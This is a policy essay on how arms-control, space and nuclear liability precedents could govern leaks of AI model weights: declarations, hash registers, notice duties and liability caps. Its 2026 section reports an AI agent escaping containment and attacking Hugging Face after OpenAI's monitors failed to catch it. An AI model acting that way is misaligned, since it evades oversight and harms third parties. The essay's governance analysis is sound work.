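In the first part of Form A, a state lists its laboratories with the highest level of containment and gives their location, size, funding and general work. In the second part, it says whether it has a biological defence programme. If so, it describes the programme's aims and budget and, for each main site, the floor area, number of staff, kinds of organisms studied and any outdoor aerosol tests. It does not have to list individual strains or the quantities it holds.

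Form B covers outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern. Under its instructions, a report is particularly important when the disease appears near a laboratory listed on form A, as in the Sverdlovsk case. States are also asked to send a first report promptly, but there is no deadline in days or hours.

The Soviet Union took part in the yearly exchange of declarations from 1987 without declaring its weapons programme. In 1992 Russia declared on Form F that an offensive programme had existed until March of that year. The form therefore recorded the breach only after the government had decided to acknowledge it.

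### Who submits the forms and who reads them

States have to submit their declaration forms by 15 April each year. In 2024 a record 113 did so, up from 106 the year before, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 108 of the 189 parties as having reported for 2025 by 12 September. The unit, a UN office with four staff posts, collects the forms and passes them on. The Convention has no larger organisation to run it.

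The head of that office, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that only 67 states had met that year's deadline, up from 39 in 2020, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). He said 35 states had never submitted anything. About 35 percent of the year's reports were public, and only other governments could read the rest.

Feakes's office does not check whether the forms are true. It has no mandate to compare a form with the laboratory it describes, and Feakes told the delegates that the exchange was not designed to assess compliance. Governments could check one another's forms, but few seem to try. At a workshop in late 2024, the office surveyed about 60 of the officials who deal with the Convention for their governments. Only 7 percent said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 29 percent said they never did. The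 sample was small and unrepresentative, but these officials were the people most likely to read the reports.

Feakes said that many of the officials who fill in their country's declaration lack legal authority to demand information from the ministries and laboratories they have to describe. An omission may therefore mean only that a laboratory did not answer a request. An agreement on permitted AI facilities could avoid this by requiring each state to pass a law obliging laboratories to answer.

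### Too slow for an alarm

Each form covers the previous calendar year, so an accident on 1 January 2026 need not appear until 15 April 2027, more than fifteen months later. If the system had existed in 1979, the Soviet Union would have had to report the Sverdlovsk outbreak by 15 April 1980, about four weeks after American newspapers did. States can also file late. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells them that a late form is much better than none, which is sensible for keeping a record but doesn't help in an emergency. Warnings need a separate procedure with deadlines measured in hours, like the one for outbreaks under the International Health Regulations.

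A yearly declaration can give other governments a baseline. Suppose the Soviet Union had declared in April 1978 that 200 people at Compound 19 were testing anthrax vaccines on animals. After the outbreak, other governments could have tested that claim by asking for the vaccine results or asking why a vaccine laboratory needed industrial dryers. If the Soviet Union had left the compound off the form, they could have asked why. Neither the declaration nor the omission would have settled whether the Soviet Union had breached the convention, since a state can disguise a weapons plant as a vaccine laboratory and an official can forget to list a building. But the Soviet government would have had to commit itself before the accident, without knowing what it would later need to cover up.

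Investigators can make a closer comparison when they have a better baseline. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and compared their mutations with those in the letters. The match led to a single flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council concluded that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores in the letters came from. Still, the comparison was possible only because investigators could find out who held the strain and obtain samples. Declaration forms that name only a kind of organism would not give them enough information to do this.

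A baseline can also help a state that faces a false accusation. In 2022 Russia used Article V to call a formal meeting about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine (CBW Events, 2022). The meeting reached no agreed conclusion, and the Security Council later rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Other governments could compare Russia's claim with a public record of the laboratories' work, though the record could not prevent Russia from making the claim.

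### The talks in 2026

Governments have tried for decades to add inspections to the Convention. Negotiations on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the members set up a working group that decides by consensus and covers seven subjects, including transparency and verification. Relations are poor enough that the members' yearly meeting in December 2025 dealt only with procedure and could not adopt a programme of work, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties.

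By the end of the Biological Weapons Convention working group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That included the whole section on confidence-building measures, which the United States and Iran had earlier asked for more time to consider. The percentage overstates how close they are to a deal, because no part binds any state until all states accept the whole report. They still disagreed about sanctions and export controls, who may pay for assistance, and whether any future verification should be legally binding.

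The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to finish the report that week. It would then go to a review conference in 2027. Even if they finish it, inspections will not follow soon, because the draft's text on verification mainly sets out what a further working group would discuss.

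### A leaked model that matches no declaration

An agreement on permitted facilities could require a much more exact baseline than the Convention does. A laboratory can use a standard calculation to produce a short code, called a hash, from a file of model weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. If the host state lodges the hash of every hazardous research model with an international body, anyone who finds a leaked file can calculate its hash and check whether it matches one of those lodged.

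If the leaked weights match those of a declared model, the match shows almost beyond doubt which model leaked, because two laboratories would never produce identical weights by chance. It also shows that the state had declared the model, so the model's existence is not a breach. The remaining question is whether the state kept its promise about containment. Under a duty of due diligence, that depends on the permits, inspections and logs. The Soviet Union pretended to be in this position when its officials spoke of vaccine research.

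A leaked model that matches nothing may be evidence of a hidden programme. If the agreement forbids states to hold undeclared models of this kind, then the breach began when the laboratory made the model, and careful storage would be no defence. The leak would have exposed the breach, as the anthrax did in Sverdlovsk. But investigators would first have to rule out several innocent explanations:

- A thief may have altered a declared model. Even light further training changes the hash, as does the quantisation that hobbyists used to shrink LLaMA. Inspectors would then need to compare the weights themselves with the copy in the facility, since a lightly altered model usually stays measurably close to its parent.
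- Someone may have copied an unfinished version. Laboratories save many versions during training, and each has its own hash.
- The model may come from somewhere else. Criminals could have made it from openly released weights, or it could belong to a country outside the agreement.
- The laboratory may have made the model after the last declaration. If states reported once a year, as they do under the Convention, a model trained in January 2026 might not appear on any list until April 2027.

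The last explanation is the easiest to rule out. If laboratories had to register a model before training it and add the hash of each saved version, no state could claim that the model was too new to appear in its yearly declaration. Ruling out the others requires technical work, and the result may remain uncertain for a model that was heavily altered or trained on another model's answers. The amount of computing needed to train the model would help narrow the search, because only a few organisations can afford the largest training runs. But unless the model can be linked to a particular laboratory, the absence of a declaration does not show who failed to make it.

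A match can also hide a breach. A state might declare a model as a small test of deception and then train it to attack power grids. If the leaked copy had that ability, the state could say that the thief had added it. Inspectors could tell whether that was true from the facility's own copy and training records, if they saw them before anyone changed them.

Registration would also spare inspectors from having to determine what the work was for, which was the hardest question in the Sverdlovsk case. Under Article I, whether a state may lawfully hold anthrax depends on its purpose, and inspectors cannot tell that from the spores alone. Nor could they tell a model's purpose from its weights, since a model trained to break into networks is equally useful to a team testing defences and to a military unit planning an attack. If the agreement banned every undeclared model of a listed kind, whatever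 its purpose, an injured state would have to prove only that the model came from the other state's territory and was not on the register.

The register would give little early warning in the worst cases, when a government loses a model it had not declared. Reporting the loss would mean admitting a breach, which it would not if the model had been declared. The government will be tempted to stay silent, as the Soviet Union was, and other countries will probably learn of the model when someone uses it.

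## Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl: paying for accidents without proof of wrongdoing

A government that loses a dangerous model has less reason to hide the loss if it can pay for the damage without admitting a breach. Treaties on spaceflight and nuclear power allow this by letting victims claim compensation without proving wrongdoing. The Soviet Union paid Canada after its satellite Cosmos 954 crashed there in 1978, but it paid other countries nothing for the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl.

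### A reactor falls on Canada

In September 1977 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a military satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris, some of it radioactive enough to kill, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Its ambassador said later that day that parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that any pollution would be insignificant. Canada immediately asked for details of the reactor but received useful information only in March and May, according to its statement of claim, which is reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Meanwhile, Canadian soldiers and nuclear officials had begun a search that lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million.

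Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and it cannot use this defence if its own activity was unlawful. The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation, which must restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the damage.

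Pedrazzi (2008) explains in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* that some lawyers conclude a launching state must pay whether or not it broke any rule, though others disagree. This liability protects people who had no part in the launch. But if two countries' satellites collide in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault.

Space law also treats private companies unusually. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and continually supervise them, and most lawyers read it as making a company's activities in space count as the state's own. The provision was a compromise between the United States, which wanted to let companies into space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep them out. An agreement on permitted AI facilities could adopt the same rule, so that an injured state would not have to show that a ministry had supervised a licensed company badly.

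### Whether a search counts as damage

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the one-year deadline. The Convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property, but the debris had injured nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that the search had been necessary to restore the land.

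Canada also relied on law outside the Convention. It argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its airspace, and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law. The Soviet Union called the crash an unintentional emergency landing. It pointed out that the space treaties require states to return astronauts and equipment that come down on their territory, which suggests that states tolerate accidental intrusions.

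Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, found the claim for mere entry extremely weak but thought Canada was entitled to the cost of the search. They imagined an army that strays across a border during a minelaying exercise and cannot say where it left the mines. The neighbouring country searches the whole area and finds only a few. In their view, the army's government owes the cost of the whole search, and would owe it even if there had been no mines, because nobody could safely use the land before someone checked it.

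The UN General Assembly largely settled the point in 1992, when it adopted principles on nuclear power in space that include properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up in compensation under the Convention. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi considers them very important for interpreting the Convention.

A similar rule would help the victims of a leaked model. A hospital that had to check its whole network after a warning could recover the cost even if it found no intruder, unlike the farmers near Pirbright, who could not recover losses caused by precautions. The hospital would still have to show it had a good reason for the check.

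### Half the money and no admission

Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. It left out interest, about $3 million worth of American help, and costs it would have paid anyway, such as the ordinary wages of government staff. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and little more than a fifth of what Canada had spent.

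*Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in a Canadian legal yearbook, cautions against treating the settlement as proof that the Convention provides too little compensation, because the governments also considered earlier lump-sum settlements, politics and whether to prolong the talks. Canada could have demanded a claims commission after a year of failed negotiations, but the commission's decision would have bound the Soviet Union only if both governments had agreed to make it binding.

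The Soviet Union never accepted liability under the Convention. While it was negotiating with Canada, it was telling the United States that tainted meat had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. The difference in law does not fully explain the difference in conduct. An honest account of Sverdlovsk could have exposed a weapons programme, while paying for the satellite accident exposed very little. The Soviet Union could also hardly deny owning the satellite, since one of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering on it.

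The Government of Canada (1981) accepted the money "in full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite, although its original claim had reserved the right to ask for more if new damage appeared. This was reasonable because searchers had already removed the dangerous debris they could find. A government that accepted the same terms three years after a leak of model weights would give up any claim for harm that criminals later caused with them.

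### Sixty-eight hours after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 in the morning on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff first suspected their own reactor and evacuated most of the site. They then found contamination outdoors, and other Swedish stations reported high readings. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east.

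Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow about an accident and learned nothing. At nine that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The statement did not give the date of the accident or any radiation levels.

Fallout from Chernobyl caused losses across Europe. Swedish reindeer herders had to throw away much of their meat, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from upland farms, in some areas until 2012. Governments compensated many of their own farmers. Britain formally reserved its right to claim against the Soviet Union, but no state brought a claim.

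Governments did not publish a common explanation for not claiming compensation over Chernobyl, but a claim would have faced considerable legal obstacles. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability, and the International Court of Justice had no jurisdiction over it without its consent. A claim under customary law would probably have required proof of carelessness inside a Soviet power station. Canada had argued in its Cosmos 954 claim that absolute liability was already a general principle of law, but the settlement left that question open.

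Much of the loss also came from food restrictions. Governments had chosen different safety limits, so the Soviet Union could argue that some of their precautions were excessive. Several of the countries with the best claims, including Sweden, Britain and West Germany, also ran reactors. If they had established that a state must pay for all the fallout from an accident, they might have had to pay under the same rule later. Governments that host AI laboratories could be just as reluctant to sue one another, so few claims might be brought under an agreement that relied on states to bring them.

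### A duty to notify "forthwith"

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a duty to warn one another much faster than on who should pay. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, they adopted the treaty reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

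The duty begins when an accident at a listed kind of facility releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government therefore cannot wait until fallout reaches another country. But the treaty sets no radiation threshold for significance, so the government that had the accident decides first whether a release is significant.

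That government must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that may be physically affected, though the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The IAEA then informs all parties to the treaty, as well as its own members and other states at risk. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times.

The government first gives notice of the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly report the facility involved, the known or suspected cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and how the release will probably develop. It has to supply only what it knows at the time and must update it later, so it can send a notice before it has finished investigating.

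Most of this list has an equivalent for a leaked model. Other governments would need to know what the model can do, how many copies have got out, which servers hold them and how quickly people are downloading them. If the model has a planted trigger, they would also need to know what the trigger is. The list of recipients fits less well. Wind and distance limit which countries fallout reaches, but anyone with an internet connection can download a file, so the first notice would have to go to every party.

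The treaty does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, which are not on its list of facilities and activities. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said in 1986 that they would voluntarily report weapons accidents. The treaty has no general military exemption, and its list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers naval reactors.

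Governments would probably ask for a similar exception for military AI. Exempting every military laboratory could leave out some of the most dangerous models. An exception for particular models would do less harm, but a stolen military model is as easy to copy as any other, and other countries would need the warning just as much.

### How nuclear operators pay

Nuclear liability treaties make the company that runs the plant pay for an accident, whereas the space convention makes a state pay. Western European countries adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention followed in 1963 for countries elsewhere. The United States had already passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them.

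Under the treaties, victims do not have to prove fault. They can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. This rule lets suppliers work without insuring against a disaster and spares victims from working out which company to sue. In return, the law usually caps what the operator owes and requires it to carry insurance or other security up to the cap.

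*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) describes three layers of cover under the Paris Convention and a supplementary treaty: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the host state and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention lets each country set more of the amounts. In the United States, each large reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, which brings the total to more than $16 billion.

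These sums would cover most accidents but not another Chernobyl. Belarus alone has estimated its losses from the explosion at $235 billion over thirty years.

The two systems would treat a leaked model differently:

| | Space convention | Nuclear conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay for a leaked model | The host state | The facility, then the host state and perhaps other members |
| Limit on payment | None | Usually a cap |
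| Who decides a claim | The governments, or a commission whose decision binds only if both agree | Normally the courts of the country where the accident happened |
| Time to claim | One year from the damage, or from learning of it and who is liable | Often 10 years for property and, under newer rules, 30 for injury |

A one-year deadline for claims would be too short for a leaked model if it ran from the date of the leak. It would be more workable if it ran from when a victim learned of both the damage and its source, as the space convention allows.

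### When a stranger has altered the copy

Suppose a thief steals a research model from a permitted facility and sells it to a stranger in another country. The stranger trains it to break into banks and uses it to rob one. The bank can sue the stranger, but the stranger has probably hidden the money, so the bank needs someone else who can pay.

Tran notes that the nuclear conventions hold an operator liable even when terrorists caused the accident, although they make an exception for war. Under the original Paris and Vienna conventions, an operator whose nuclear material was stolen could remain liable for damage from the material for up to twenty years after the theft. An operator that has paid compensation can recover it from a person who caused the damage on purpose. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise treats nuclear law as a precedent for making AI developers pay when inadequate security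 leads to harm.

Under this approach the facility would pay the bank, even though the stranger had altered the model. This is hard on the facility, but of the two, only the facility could have guarded the weights. Excusing it whenever somebody had changed the copy would leave the duty with almost no effect, because anyone with the weights can retrain them in an afternoon.

The comparison weakens as the copies spread. Stolen uranium is depleted as it is used, but a stolen file can serve thousands of criminals at once. Each of them adds something, until the facility's contribution to any one robbery is small. An agreement could require the victim to show that the leaked model made the crime materially easier, and could end the facility's liability after a fixed number of years. The first condition could be difficult to meet, because a bank may never learn which model the robber used.

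A leak may also have several possible sources. If three facilities hold identical copies of a model, no one can tell from the leaked file which facility lost it. When states launch a satellite together, the space convention lets the victim claim full compensation from any of them, and the states then divide the cost among themselves. The same rule for shared models would give each facility a reason to watermark its copy, since the watermark could prove that the leaked copy came from another facility.

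### Putting a price on a lasting risk

Canada could calculate its loss from Cosmos 954 because its search for debris ended. Workers collected the debris and sent it for testing, and Canada added up the bills. No search can establish that every copy of a leaked model is gone, so other countries may remain less safe for years without suffering a specific loss.

The cost of precautions is the easiest part of a claim to calculate. A bank can produce invoices for the extra security it bought after a warning, and Canada's method would limit the claim to costs the bank would not otherwise have had. Banks spend heavily on security anyway, so they would argue at length about which costs the leak had caused.

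A claimant could also try to price the risk itself. Suppose a leak raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by half a percentage point. The added expected loss in the first year is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. If the added risk halves every year as defences improve, the total over time is $50 million + $25 million + $12.5 million + ..., which approaches $100 million. If it falls by only 10 percent a year, the total approaches $500 million. A model that can exploit particular software flaws may be closer to the first case, and one that gives advice on growing pathogens closer to the second.

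Nobody could supply the inputs to this calculation with much confidence. If experts differed by a factor of ten over the added chance of an attack, they would also differ by a factor of ten over the bill. The payment would also be wrong in almost every outcome, because the claimant would receive $100 million for a loss that never happened if no attack came, and only 1 percent of its loss if one did.

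It would be better to pay for reasonable precautions at once and for actual harm when it occurs, using money set aside in a fund. The space convention already lets a state revise a claim until a year after the full extent of the damage is known. The fund would also protect victims if the facility went out of business in the meantime, but it would not compensate people for increased risk alone.

### Whether a cap makes laboratories careless

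A cap on liability gives a company less reason to prevent losses above the cap. But bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can make it take more care.

Suppose a laboratory is worth $2 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a leak will cause $100 billion of damage. A precaution costing $20 million a year would halve that chance and save society $50 million a year on average. The laboratory can lose only $2 billion, so the precaution would save it just $1 million a year on average, and it would not buy it.

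Now suppose the law caps liability at $50 billion and makes the laboratory insure up to the cap. The same precaution saves the insurer an average of $25 million a year. If the insurer passes on enough of that saving through a lower premium, the laboratory will pay the $20 million. A precaution costing $30 million would still be worth the money to society, but neither the laboratory nor its insurer would pay for it. In this example, insurance up to the cap leads to less care than full insurance but more than no insurance. If the laboratory were worth $200 billion, the cap would only reduce what it stood to lose.

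Trout also argues that a cap much above roughly $200 billion would make companies do less work rather than work more carefully. He thinks the companies that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that insurance would correct this by making them pay a premium for the danger in advance.

Nuclear power provides only limited evidence about liability caps. No American accident has come close to the cap. Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst at a commercial plant there, cost insurers about $71 million. Japan had no cap when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, but its owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had not protected it against a tsunami as high as one its own staff had calculated in 2008. The company carried ¥120 billion of insurance for the site, and compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion. Unlimited liability did not make the company careful, and the government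 still had to provide much of the financing. One company's failure does not show that caps are harmless, and strict regulators may matter more than whether liability is capped.

Insurers can act partly as regulators. Trout describes how American nuclear insurers inspect plants with their own engineers. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once helped force out a utility's two top executives by sending warnings the utility had ignored to its board and the government regulator. AI insurers could similarly demand better security, but they would have almost no record of past leaks on which to base premiums. They would also need access to secret facilities, which creates another way for information to leak. Letting them inspect the security without giving them the weights would be safer.

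### The legal arguments of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led lawyers to ask whether existing national law makes AI companies liable without proof of fault. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not sue for now, so no court will soon answer the question in that case. In the same article, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently.

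American courts impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for activities such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way because nobody can completely remove the danger to computer systems. Juries would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical harm, and would have to extend it to cover stolen data or money.

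The July attack does not fit this argument perfectly. Dynamite can throw rock unexpectedly even when everyone is careful, but OpenAI had failed to use monitors that it later estimated would have raised the alarm in time, which looks more like ordinary negligence. Strict liability would still have made a claim easier, since Hugging Face would not have needed OpenAI's internal records to prove carelessness. Porcaro's proposal also suits outside action better than a weight leak. It might make the model's user and host jointly liable, but after a theft these could be a criminal and a cloud provider, and the laboratory that lost the file might pay nothing.

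The English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* puts the duty on whoever kept the dangerous thing. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) finds that an escaped agent fits the old description of something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". But later judges have narrowed the rule. The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, though not how it came about, and the courts now treat the rule as part of the law on neighbouring land. They also recognise a defence when a stranger's unforeseeable act caused the escape. A laboratory would raise this defence after a theft, but it would be less likely to succeed if the thief had used a weakness the laboratory knew about.

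According to the blog, English courts are unlikely to create a new form of strict liability for AI, because victims can usually claim in negligence. The blog also suggests that OpenAI might not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have seen the flaw in its software. OpenAI's report, published two days before the post, weakens that defence, since staff had noticed agents reaching the internet in May. Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted in the eNCA article, warned that later defendants will find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen such an attack. Negligence law may therefore become more useful to victims with each accident, but they will still have to prove what happened inside the laboratory.

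Trout proposes a statute under which only the developers of the most advanced models would pay for a defined class of critical incidents, up to a cap and without proof of fault. The class would include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, so an insurer might become involved after a near miss. A statute would be clearer than waiting for judges to adapt liability rules about dynamite and reservoirs.

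Tran gives several reasons why the nuclear system may not transfer to AI as a whole. Governments might not agree on what counts as an AI incident. Many companies alter and combine models, so there is often no obvious operator. A small company in a poor country could not afford the insurance. If the state covered the largest losses, taxpayers would carry the risk while private companies kept the profits. Competition between the United States and China would make a common fund hard to negotiate. A treaty also does little for victims if the country with the dangerous laboratory has not joined it, as the Soviet Union had not before Chernobyl.

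Several of these objections are weaker for permitted facilities. There would be few of them, each would have a named operator, and a permit could require insurance before the first model arrived. Tran notes that public money is easier to justify when a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A government that licenses a facility because it wants the safety research could fairly share the cost. A small university laboratory might still be unable to buy insurance for a leading model that lacks safeguards. The state could then insure the laboratory directly, or let the laboratory's researchers work with the model at a larger facility.

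## Accident or breach: what the cases show

Insurance can pay victims without anyone deciding who was at fault, but other governments will still want to know whether the host state broke its commitments. Nine past cases give some guidance.

| Case | Was the activity permitted? | Was care lacking? | Was notice prompt? | Did anyone treat it as a breach? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Yes | Nobody had to decide | No | Canada did, but settled without an admission | The Soviet Union, about half the claim |
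| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | Probably | No, and the explanation was false | The United States suspected one | Russia compensated families |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | No, 68 hours | No state brought a claim | The countries affected bore their own losses |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Yes | Yes | No, about four weeks | Only China, which disciplined officials | No known foreign losses |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once vets had a diagnosis | No foreign state did | The British government and farmers |
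| COVID-19 notice, 2019–20 | Origin disputed | Disputed | Probably a day or so late | Critics did, but no international court | Each country bore its own losses |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Yes | Arguably | No duty to give it | No | Nobody |
| OpenAI's test models, 2026 | Yes | Yes | A day after OpenAI traced the attack, eight days after it ended | California did, under its own law | Not settled |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | Yes | Probably | Published a week after discovery | No | No known losses |

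Sverdlovsk is the only case in which the work itself was forbidden, and the Soviet Union hid that accident for longer than any other. This fits the idea that governments lie about accidents that would expose forbidden work, but it is a single case. Governments can also be slow to report accidents in lawful work, as in Beijing and Chernobyl. Only the British government clearly reported on time, and it had a 24-hour treaty deadline and long experience with the disease.

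Care was lacking, or arguably lacking, in all seven cases where outsiders could judge it. Careless laboratories may have most of the accidents, but investigators also look for lapses after an accident and seldom visit sites with equally bad drains where nothing has escaped. A tribunal that asks after every leak whether somebody could have done more will nearly always find that somebody could have.

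Payment depended more on treaties than on fault, as the contrast between Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl shows.

The breach column is the weakest guide to a future agreement. In most of these cases, no state had made a commitment that the accident could breach, so other governments' silence does not mean they would forgive a leak that did breach one. The table also omits every leak that a government successfully hid, so it cannot show how often governments admit leaks.

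### Three ways to judge a leak

Drafters could make every leak a breach by imposing an obligation of result. Other countries face the same lasting danger whether or not the host was careful, and under this rule they would not have to prove what happened inside its laboratory. Governments accepted a similar rule in the 1963 test ban, which applies regardless of how carefully a test was contained. It forbids underground nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists.

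Underground tests by both superpowers later leaked debris across borders. The two governments exchanged complaints, but neither left the treaty. If careful states break a rule every few years, other governments get used to breaches and stop reacting to them. The strict rule, which counts any leak as a breach, would also do more harm to reporting in AI than it did in nuclear testing. Debris reached other countries' instruments whatever the testing government said, but a copied file may go unnoticed for years. A government that reported one under this rule would be confessing to a breach.

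A care rule would treat the leak as an accident unless the host had failed to take the care it promised. This is fairer to diligent hosts, and safety research needs countries willing to host it. It also bases blame on failures a ministry can correct, such as ignoring an inspection report. However, the logs and witnesses are in the host's territory, and a foreign government might wait a year for an account that the host has shaped. And since inquiries nearly always find a lapse, the care rule could end up giving the same result as the strict rule, but after a long investigation. Drafters could limit this risk by listing the required safeguards in advance, so that a tribunal checks a list instead of imagining what a perfect laboratory would have done.

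The remaining option is a notice rule, under which leaks are treated leniently but late or false notice is always a breach. Strictness about notice makes sense because the host decides whether to send it, outsiders can see its date, and a warning is most useful in the first hours. Arms control offers a precedent for the leniency. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, but engineers could not predict yields exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, according to FAS. Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches, and the United States added that it would review each one to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

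Some American officials disliked this arrangement. Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, called the original oral understanding "too loose" and warned of serious difficulties in monitoring compliance. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. His worry was reasonable, because an allowance for small breaches is hard to police if nobody can measure their size. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the yields.

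The precedent also concerns a less harmful kind of breach than a serious leak. A 160-kiloton test does no more harm abroad than a 150-kiloton one, but a single stolen model might do a great deal. The same leniency suits a copy found on an unapproved machine in the same facility much better than a leading model posted on a file-sharing network.

Strict deadlines can also weaken the notice rule if laboratories control when they start. American listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. According to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, critics of such rules argue that firms may manipulate information about an incident to delay disclosure. A laboratory could similarly delay notice by postponing the meeting at which it concludes that a leak has occurred. Starting the deadline at the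 first alarm in a log that staff cannot edit would make this harder.

### A leak on purpose

A state could also exploit leniency by disguising a deliberate transfer as a theft. Suppose an agreement forbids states to transfer a model that can attack power grids, and one state wants an ally to have it. An official tells an engineer to leave a copy where the ally's agents will find it. Within hours, the ministry reports a theft, expresses regret and pays compensation. The transfer is a breach because the engineer acted on the state's instructions, but other governments see only a prompt notice that looks honest. The care rule would not stop this either, since the state could prepare excellent records and blame one disloyal employee.

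Still, this is an odd way to smuggle a model. The state could secretly hand its ally a drive, whereas reporting a theft brings inspectors to the facility and prompts every other government to look for the model. The false report is useful mainly as a cover story if someone later finds the ally with a copy whose watermark leads back to the facility. It would be easier to hand over the model quietly and claim a theft only if the transfer came to light, but that claim would come months late and violate the notice rule.

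Publicity would not deter a state that wanted everyone to have the model, perhaps to wreck the agreement. In that case, only evidence of who gave the order would distinguish a staged leak from a real one.

Drafters can reduce the reward for staging a leak without requiring proof of intent. They could forbid every party to keep or use a leaked model, so an ally that received one would be in breach as soon as others found it with a copy. They could also presume that the host deliberately transferred the model if it turned up in another government's hands and the host could not explain how it got there. But a real theft by foreign spies would look the same, so the host should be able to rebut the presumption with its logs.

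### When reporting pays

A government that has lost a model must decide whether to say so. Suppose it weighs only cost. Let R be the cost of reporting, S the cost if it conceals the leak and others find out, and q the chance that they do. Reporting costs R for certain, while concealment costs q × S on average. The state therefore reports if

R < q × S

If S is 100, a state that loses 10 by reporting will report if the chance of discovery is above 0.1. If it loses 40 by reporting, the chance must be above 0.4.

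Economists have long used this reasoning. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that when offenders report themselves, the authorities don't have to spend money detecting them, and the offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

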